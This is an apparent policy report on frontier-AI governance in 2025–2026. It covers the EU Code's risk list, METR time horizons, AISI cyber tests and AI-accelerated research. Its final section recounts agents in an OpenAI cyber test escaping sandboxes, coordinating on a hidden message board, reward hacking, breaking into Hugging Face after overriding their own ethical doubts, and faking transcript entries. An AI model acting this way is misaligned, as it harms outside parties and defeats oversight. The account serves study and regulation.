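The fiercest argument was about discrimination. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, objected in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the March draft left discrimination and privacy out of the risks providers had to assess. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk expressly covers fundamental rights, and recital 110 mentions harmful bias. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil-society groups added that the draft was out of step with the international scientific report on AI safety and would be a poor model for later technical standards.

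The definition also supports the other side, because it limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced models. Simple software can discriminate against job applicants, and the AI Act has separate rules for recruitment systems. Yet a bias in one widely used model could spread to thousands of products at once, and no single recruitment firm could see or correct it. Under the final text, providers must consider discrimination and privacy when they compile their longer list, but may decide that neither is a systemic risk of their model.

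### The evidence on manipulation

Harmful manipulation stayed on the list through every change, but its definition narrowed. The November draft included misinformation, loss of trust in the media and the oversimplification of knowledge. The July text focuses on strategic influence over large populations or important decision-makers, particularly through long conversations and where people can't tell they are being influenced.

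Two findings from earlier models are relevant to this risk, but neither shows how large it is. OpenAI rated o1 a medium risk for persuasion in 2024, though it was assessing its own product. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with human feedback in which models became more convincing without becoming more accurate. This is closer to manipulation, but the participants were judging answers to questions, which is very different from choosing how to vote.

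One reason for doubt is that campaigns can already hire persuasive people. But a canvasser who has 40 conversations a day would need 2,500 working days to have 100,000. Software can hold many conversations in parallel, so even a system only as persuasive as a canvasser would make a campaign far cheaper.

Still, persuasion isn't always manipulation. A system might raise more money for a charity because it answers questions patiently and accurately, and few people would want a regulator to prevent that. The Code addresses distortion, which depends on whether the claims are true, whether the system exploits a weakness and whether the listener knows who is behind it. Changing one person's mind in a conversation doesn't show that a campaign could change an election, where people hear from rival campaigns and their friends.

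Providers must define measurable risk tiers for manipulation, which is difficult in practice. They may use other criteria only for systemic risks outside the four specified ones, and only if measurable tiers don't suit the risk. A provider could measure how often a model changes people's minds compared with a skilled person, and separately how often it uses false claims to do so. A model that scored high on both would be more worrying than one that persuaded people with accurate information, but a test on a few hundred volunteers would still be weak evidence of how much the model could influence a minister or a whole electorate.

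Article 5 of the AI Act also prohibits certain harmful manipulation and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The European Commission considers these bans particularly relevant to agents and notes that developers may need to design safeguards to comply. Unlike the Code, the bans apply to AI systems of any size, so a firm that builds a manipulative sales agent on a small model can break the law even if the agent poses no systemic risk.

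### What other governments wrote down

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

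New York's RAISE Act is similar. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered incidents causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national standards committee published in September 2025, has a much wider scope. It groups risks into those from the technology itself, those from its use, and the wider effects on society. It covers loss of human control and the spread of knowledge about weapons, as well as everyday problems such as unreliable output. Singapore's January 2026 framework for agentic AI is the only one of these documents written specifically for agents. It is mainly for organisations that deploy them, which in the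 accounting example would be the software firm and the shop.

| Instrument | Main risks | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security Chapter | Weapons, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| California's SB 53 | Weapons, unsupervised cyberattacks and serious crimes, evasion of control | Binding since January 2026 |
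| New York's RAISE Act | Weapons and serious harm from a model acting without meaningful human involvement | Binding from January 2027 |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Technical flaws, misuse and wider social effects, including loss of control | Guidance |
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Mistaken or unauthorised actions, bias, data breaches, disruption of connected systems | Voluntary |

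The two American laws define more clearly how bad an outcome must be, while the Code gives clearer guidance on how to look for danger beforehand. This difference matters for cases like GTG-1002, a campaign in which people approved each important step. Under California's definition, it might not count as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, even if the damage had passed $1 billion. The Code would cover it, because its definition of cyber offence includes helping people to attack. California's definition also leaves out manipulation, which rarely kills anyone in a single incident.

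The European, Californian and Chinese documents all list weapons and loss of control as risks, which suggests that these concerns aren't unique to the EU. This overlap is weaker evidence that the risks are large, because the governments were reading much of the same research.

### Objections to the list

Some critics thought the rules would burden smaller developers. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), published two days after the March draft, welcomed some changes but objected that the draft enshrined two of the "most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency. Hugging Face hosts models that many small teams build on, so it had reason to worry about rules designed around a few large companies. Industry representatives also argued that compulsory outside testing would use up scarce expertise while the tests were still immature.

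The chairs had tried to limit the burden. They wrote the chapter assuming that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. Small and medium-sized companies may give less detail in their reports, and a model that is no riskier than an earlier safe one needs less testing. But in a statement published with the chapter, the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or make clear that the duties apply only to risks at the frontier. If the Commission does neither, a process designed for a dozen rich companies could apply to many companies that have less money and are not at the frontier.

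Another criticism is that a binding regime shouldn't rest on speculative risks. This applies most obviously to loss of control, since Summerfield and colleagues had found much of the evidence for scheming too weak to support strong claims. The drafters answer with the precautionary principle, under which a lack of complete scientific data is no reason to ignore a serious danger. The chapter also allows a provider to judge the risk low after assessing it.

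That seems a fair answer for a duty to investigate, which is a small burden compared with the harm it might prevent. It is less convincing for a duty to hold back a model, because that decision depends on a tier for loss of control, and researchers don't agree on what such a tier should measure. A badly chosen test could delay a harmless model or allow the release of a dangerous one.

The chapter partly addresses effects between agents, despite criticism that it overlooks them. Its lists include collusion, failed coordination and interactions with other AI systems, and a provider must test its model in the scaffolds it expects customers to use. But the chapter applies to model providers, and each assesses only its own models. If a firm combines a lead agent from one laboratory with worker agents from another, both laboratories may properly find their models acceptable while nobody tests the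 combination. Neither laboratory has access to the version of the other's model with the fewest safeguards, and the final text doesn't require the firm to test anything.

The European Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary and has left open whether it will develop further strategies for them. It has invited bids for technical help with AI safety, including a contract to evaluate the safety and security of agents. The chairs asked for more: a review of the chapter about every two years, a unit in the AI Office to follow developments at the frontier, and 100 staff in the office's safety unit. They explained that the office's existing experts were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was nobody's job to look ahead.

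## Late 2025 to September 2026: faster progress and stronger cyber capability

The chairs of the Code of Practice wanted a unit in the AI Office that would look ahead. The best-known tool for doing so is METR's chart of the length of tasks that AI agents can complete. Fox calls it a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report* in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*. Between late 2025 and spring 2026, the line on the chart steepened, then went beyond the range that METR's tasks could measure. That spring, a model took over a simulated company network from start to finish in a British government test, and the European Commission found it couldn't get access to the model.

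### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed the measure because the practical meaning of benchmark scores is unclear. A score of 60% on one test says nothing about 60% on another, but every task takes a person some amount of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

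1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can mark.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks as fast as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours average to two. Where it has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
3. An agent attempts every task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
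4. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds the point where the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's leading model of February 2026, h is about 12 hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes the figure from METR's data file. Together the two values imply a β of about 0.6. The curve then gives the model a 74% chance on a two-hour task, 50% on a 12-hour task and still 40% on a 24-hour one.

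| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
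| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The first four values come from METR's January 2026 table. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 25%, and the later rows include the correction.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed lacked the background that an existing employee has, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a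 new hire.

The 80% horizon matters more than the 50% horizon for someone deciding which tasks to delegate to an agent without checking the result, and it grew more slowly over the winter. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose from about 49 to 70 minutes.

### Why values above 16 hours are unreliable

When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It had too few long tasks. In January, the suite contained 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those 31. None was longer than 30 hours. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the data give little indication of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

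Opus 4.6 was already close to this limit. Its curve is so flat that raising its success rate on 12-hour tasks by five percentage points, at the same slope, would move the horizon from 12 hours to nearly 17. In March, METR (2026) tried several reasonable changes to the analysis. Excluding publicly available tasks lowered the horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success, although the model had failed a few, lowered it to about 9 hours, because the curve no longer had to be flat to fit those failures. Random error in the estimated task lengths may also inflate the horizon, by an amount METR could hardly determine. METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in either direction.

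Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. Timing three specialists on each of 50 tasks that take a working week would mean paying for 6,000 hours of skilled work, and some of the specialists would fail. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published on 20 November, six months after the warning. It includes tasks far longer than the old ones and some that are more open-ended.

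### Doubling times and a two-year law

METR's original data showed the horizon doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Most of the difference comes from the choice of period, because the trend is steeper when fitted only to recent years. The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. With the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89, for a largely overlapping group of models.

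If the doubling time is d, growth over a period T is a factor of 2^(T/d). Two years is a realistic time for making a rule, and Mondaq calls it something like a decade in AI. The Commission's power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began two years after the Act entered into force in August 2024.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 50% horizon, models since 2019 | 7 months | 11-fold |
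| METR, 50% horizon, models since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold |
| METR, 50% horizon, models since 2024 | 89 days | About 300-fold |
| METR's data at 80%, since late 2024, including Mythos Preview, as the UK AI Security Institute calculates it | 4 months | 64-fold |

Suppose agents have a one-hour horizon when officials start drafting a rule. By the time the rule applies, the horizon would be 11 hours with a seven-month doubling time, or 64 hours (eight working days) with a four-month doubling time. An official who misjudges the doubling time by these three months would therefore misjudge the horizon by a factor of six.

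The calculation assumes a constant doubling time, which nobody can guarantee for two years. It also assumes that the ability a regulator fears grows along with performance on METR's software tasks. Horizons in other fields also rise exponentially, but from very different starting points. Finally, the calculation assumes that officials write the rule for the models available at the start and never revise it. The AI Act partly avoids this problem because its definition of high-impact capabilities moves with the most advanced models, but its compute threshold stays fixed unless the Commission changes it.

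Recent measurements support the faster estimates. The horizon grew about 12-fold in the twelve months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6. It would have grown 3.3-fold with a seven-month doubling time and 8-fold with a four-month one. Even the bottom of Opus 4.6's confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is above the seven-month trend.

Officials can also calculate how long a limit would last. If they set it at eight times the current ability, the best models would reach it after three doublings, which would take 21 months at the slower rate and 12 months at the faster one. At the faster rate, models would reach the limit halfway through a two-year process.

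### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber abilities on "ranges", simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

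In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that the earlier version had failed. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

With only ten attempts, a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65% could plausibly produce three successes, so the rise from three to six might be luck. If the rise is real, a small improvement at each step could explain it. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of each other, raising the success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4% would raise the chance of completing the whole attack from 30% to 60%.

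The ranges are easier to attack than a real company's network because they have no defenders watching and fewer defensive tools, and the model isn't penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI also gave Mythos Preview access to the network and told it to attack. The institute concluded that the model can attack at least small, weakly defended systems without help, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against good defences.

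AISI also estimates time horizons for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate and a separate suite of narrower exercises. In November 2025 it estimated a doubling time of 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Over 24 months, the November estimate implies 8-fold growth and the February estimate 34-fold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than both trends predicted. AISI doesn't know whether they belong to a new, faster trend, partly because its suite, like METR's, has too few long tasks to measure them. Only six would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

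These results come from agents limited to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI keeps the limit to compare models over time, and accepts that it understates what they can do. Without it, the best models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a horizon. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that limit. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rises log-linearly with inference compute, with no plateau. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds roughly the same amount of progress. As with o3 on ARC-AGI-1, someone who uses more compute than the evaluator could get further than the test result suggests.

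A developer can keep such a model from the public, but only until open-weight models catch up. AISI found that one open-weight model trailed the best closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. If the 4-to-7-month gap applied to Mythos Preview, anyone could download a comparable model at some point between August and November 2026. The gap may not apply, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step.

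OpenAI's own cybersecurity ratings rose as well. It rated o1 low in 2024. In February 2026, as a precaution, it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High", one grade below the top rating of "Critical". This was the first model it had launched at that grade. OpenAI was again grading its own product, but this grade is more credible because it was inconvenient for the company.

### Brussels asks for access

Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected technology and cybersecurity firms under Project Glasswing, so that defenders could repair weaknesses before attackers had a similar model. According to Mondaq, staged access for vetted users is one of the suggested safeguards in guidance on systemic risk. But the restriction also kept out the officials responsible for enforcing the AI Act.

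The Commission wanted access because the AI Office would eventually have to judge the model's risks, and because European institutions, power grids and hospitals might contain weaknesses that the model could find. Lucilla Sioli, the office's director, told a committee of the European Parliament on 6 May that the jump in cyber ability was linked to improvement in the model's other abilities. She expected other models to follow soon and to strain Europe's capacity to defend itself, according to LaCasse in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

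By then the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. The company had also declined to meet members of the Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. OpenAI then offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative. Its negotiator, the former British finance minister George Osborne, wrote to the Commission and said the company was also contacting national governments. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, welcomed the offer and called it an ideal outcome for the talks with Anthropic as well. He avoided the question when asked whether the Commission had formally requested Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

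By May 2026 the British institute had tested Mythos Preview directly, although it issues no binding rules. Britain had an established testing team and a working relationship with the developer. The European Commission, which enforces binding law, had not tested the model directly. Enforcement of the duties in that law didn't start until 2 August, and Regnier said that after that date the Commission would ensure it received access "if needed".

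An official with the legal power to demand a model still needs people who can test it and a secure place to do so. When journalists asked the Commission how it would stop such a model from leaking from its offices, it gave no specifics. A regulator that relies on a company to offer access also has little influence over which version it sees, with what tools and for how long. The company may offer access when doing so helps it compete with a rival.

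Some people in Brussels didn't think the lack of access was urgent. Hans de Vries, formerly of ENISA's management board, told the Parliament that firms were already using less sophisticated models to repair their own software, and that he expected a painful few years rather than a catastrophe. Despina Spanou of the Commission's digital department pointed to ordinary work that doesn't require access to any particular model, such as applying the EU's existing cybersecurity laws. Her argument fits AISI's results, since the networks the model compromised in testing had weak defences, but it doesn't help a regulator decide whether the next model is safe to release.

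### Success on tests and success at work

The strongest doubts about the trend are about whether test results carry over to real jobs. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most work has neither. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. METR (2026) also published a warning by one of the measure's main authors that many readers overstate its precision.

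Transformer's *Against the METR graph* makes the case more harshly, objecting that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a very small, biased sample of METR's peers. The sample does affect the scale. If an experienced employee would need one hour for a task that took METR's contractors four, a four-hour horizon is a one-hour horizon for that employee's work. A constant error like this would lower every point on the chart by the same factor and leave the doubling time unchanged.

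In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam also disputes the growth rate. Using data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI, he found that the tasks agents complete in practice are far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted. If agents could handle real tasks only a tenth as long as METR's, but the length doubled just as fast, real work would lag behind the tests by a constant 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the four-month rate. If the length grows more slowly, the gap keeps widening, and a regulator could wait much longer. Four months of data from one company can't settle whether the lag is constant or growing, and Anthropic has released nothing as detailed.

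METR's November update adds some support for the doubters. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found its clearest evidence of acceleration in programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatic checks. It cautioned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

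Expert forecasts also imply slower progress than the chart does. In large surveys of AI researchers, the median date by which machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people has been decades away. But that is a demanding standard, and forecasters have often underestimated how quickly benchmark scores would rise.

These doubts apply less to cyber risk. Breaking into a computer is more like a benchmark task than like running a department, because the attacker finds out at once whether a step worked and can try again. Agents had already done much of this work outside a laboratory in the GTG-1002 campaign, where poor judgement about research plans or philosophy would have done little to protect the targets.

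### AI that speeds up AI research

Most estimates of future progress assume that people do the research. If AI does a growing share of it, better models could help produce the next ones sooner. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its successor without human help.

Anthropic has set itself an early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey that METR considered too small and too loosely worded to show much about overall risk. By September, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic was estimating in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, though not a sustained doubling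 of the pace of progress.

METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores showed a 1.9-fold speed-up (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, and tentatively estimated that AI use accounted for about 80% of it.

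The figure depends considerably on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR also acknowledged that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the figure, and that the index measures only work that is easy to check.

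Employees using the best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain isn't the company's. Even if the answers were accurate, the company would speed up much less than its staff. Suppose a share f of the work of building a model goes s times faster and the rest is unchanged. The whole process then goes

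1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times as fast. With s = 12 and f = 0.55, the result is about 2. If that 55% took no time at all, the result would still be only 2.2, because the company would be waiting for the other 45%, which might consist of long training runs and decisions that people still make. A much larger acceleration would require AI to take over more of the remaining work. Researchers told METR that they mostly used AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. It saw no evidence of an obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

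At Anthropic's invitation, METR also reviewed the company's August risk report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If so, the warning came nearly four months late.

### The evidence dilemma

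The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for regulators, in which models improve quickly while evidence about their risks appears slowly and is hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early may entrench ineffective measures, but that waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm.

The results of the Massachusetts laboratory trial, for example, were published about eight months after the trial began. In that time, an ability grows 2.2-fold if it doubles every seven months and fourfold if it doubles every four months.

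AI that speeds up AI research makes this worse, because models go out of date sooner while studies of them take as long as before. Suppose the horizon doubles every four months for a year, and faster research then halves the doubling time to two months for the next year. The horizon would grow 512-fold over the two years, instead of 64-fold. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because METR's twofold speed-up concerns a benchmark index at one company.

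The evidence is also becoming harder for outsiders to see. METR's estimate was higher than the 1.7 times in an Anthropic system card because METR could include models that the company hadn't released. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes him arguing that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it is much weaker as an argument against showing them to a regulator in confidence.

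Early rules can entrench mistakes, as the AI Act shows. Its compute threshold dates from just before reasoning models, and two years later experts and governments were still asking the Commission to update it. A legislature that had fixed a maximum time horizon in early 2025 would have chosen a measure that stopped working within about a year. Early rules also take up the time of officials such as those in the AI Office's small evaluation unit, who can't test for the risks of 2026 while they are administering a test designed for those of 2023.

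This argument is stronger against rules that depend on a particular forecast, such as a ceiling on compute or on the number of steps an agent may take, than against a duty to test models, report the results and let qualified outsiders check them. If progress is slow, as Naam expects, such a duty costs developers some money and officials learn that they can relax. If it is fast, officials find out while they can still respond. The rule can then fix a schedule for reviews and leave other requirements open to change. With a four-month doubling time, a review every two years allows 64-fold growth between reviews, while a review every six months allows less than threefold.

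## July to December 2026: agents outside their limits and the regulators' response

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability escaped their closed environments and broke into Hugging Face, a site where many developers share AI models and data. Four days after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible. Less than two weeks later, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act. Its first hard case was therefore a model that did damage before it was released, and lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such a case.

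### A test with impossible tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, the agent must use a given software weakness to obtain a hidden piece of data, known as a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that stop customers from using its models for attacks, to measure what the models could do. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the company launched tens of thousands of agents. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of what followed. Some agents ran on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

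OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox without internet access. But the sandboxes shared a server from which agents could download ordinary software packages.

Some of the tasks in ExploitGym were impossible because they involved weaknesses that nobody could exploit. It isn't always clear whether an attacker can exploit a given weakness. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that the models had solved.

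### How the agents came to work together

The agents began leaving each other messages during training. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note on the package server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By late May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server, partly using information from the board. OpenAI believes the messaging grew out of separate training that taught agents to cooperate. Its monitors found that serious cases became more frequent over one of the training runs that produced the internal model.

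OpenAI cleared the board in early July while repairing the server, without recognising what the board was for. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task started a new board by asking for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents joined and sent over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents, so if that means at least 20,000, at most about 6% of them took part.

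The agents improvised something like a team under a lead agent. METR found that one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and that the recipients often passed parts on to others. Some agents looked for others with little computing budget left and pressed them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but produce information for the rest. An agent working alone could not have done this, because a failed experiment would have ended its run. But agents also sometimes blocked each other's work or ignored requests to stop.

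### What they were looking for

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without exploiting the weakness. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag, so they spent the next days looking for ways to make a false solution look genuine. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents could have handed in their flags at once, and their attack on another company gained them no points.

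Agents turned to Hugging Face because they expected to find records of other ExploitGym runs there. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws to get into the company's servers, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to help, bringing the total to about 700. According to the OpenAI technical report, they ran commands on 41 servers, took full control of at least one, and copied limited internal data and four private collections of code.

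The two investigations differ somewhat on why the agents attacked. OpenAI says a primary reason was to find solutions online, as did early press coverage. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, because many were already confident that their tasks had no solution. Both accounts describe reward hacking, but METR's better explains why the agents carried on for days after they had the flags.

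Many agents wrote in their chains of thought that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but joined anyway. One agent stopped because it had no permission to touch a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. A few agents left the board or argued against particular steps, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined.

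That percentage doesn't describe agents in general, because most of the agents on the board had found it when they were stuck and looking for a way to cheat. It does suggest that refusals by individual agents are a weak safeguard in a large group. If 99% of 1,200 agents had refused, 12 would still have been left, and the attack needed only one agent to find the way in.

At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contain false entries, because agents had found a way to run one command while the transcript showed another. The entries METR found were small trials, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed better-hidden ones. The agents' written reasoning always described the scorer as the target of such tricks, never a human reader. Still, the false entries weaken the case for relying on action logs if chains of thought become uninformative, as developers might, because those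 logs help only if the agent can't alter them. In July the chain of thought was the better record, since the agents seemed uninterested in disguising it, possibly because OpenAI tries not to train on it.

METR's account has limits too. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. Their only payment was free computing credits, of which they used about $400,000 worth. OpenAI chose the period they could study and could remove non-public information. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to read them. They acknowledged that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced their drafting, but they stand by their conclusions.

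### What OpenAI noticed, and when

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the first message board and reached the internet | An internal team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal research network | An alert led staff to the test and the board; they advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package server, which they now controlled | Took the server offline, withdrew credentials and repaired known flaws |
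| 7–8 July | Started a new board and reached the internet again | Resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Detected nothing |
| 19 July | Gained full control of an internal research cluster | An alert began the investigation |
| 20–21 July | | Linked the agents to Hugging Face, told the company, then told the public |

An alert exposed the break-in eight days after it happened. Nearly eight weeks passed between the first internal sighting of the board and the discovery of what it had led to. The staff who responded on 27 June knew that agents were using the server to exchange messages, but according to the OpenAI report, the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't understand the board's significance in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the report as an account of several missed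 warnings. The fault was mostly organisational, because the tools had raised alarms but the company lacked clear rules about who should stop a test.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of chains of thought whenever it trains or tests models of this strength with tools. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company estimates that its August monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The estimate may be optimistic, since by August the company knew what to look for.

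### Reasoning, numbers and the test itself

Three causes overlap in the Hugging Face case, and each suggests a different remedy.

The first is long reasoning. OpenAI found that agents using exceptionally high reasoning effort were responsible for most of the incident, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. But agents stop when they finish a solvable task, so those that reasoned longest were bound to include many with impossible tasks. The correlation therefore doesn't show that more reasoning by itself makes an agent more dangerous. Training may have mattered as much, because the internal model had earned rewards for probing its surroundings. OpenAI is now training models to report a broken task and stop.

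The number of agents made a rare event likely. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board that others can find, the chance of getting a board is about 0.1% in a test with ten agents and about 86% with 20,000 (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). Once a board existed, every agent on it could use the others' discoveries, and a method that took one agent days to find took the next agent minutes. An evaluator who had tested the same model with a handful of agents would probably have seen none of this.

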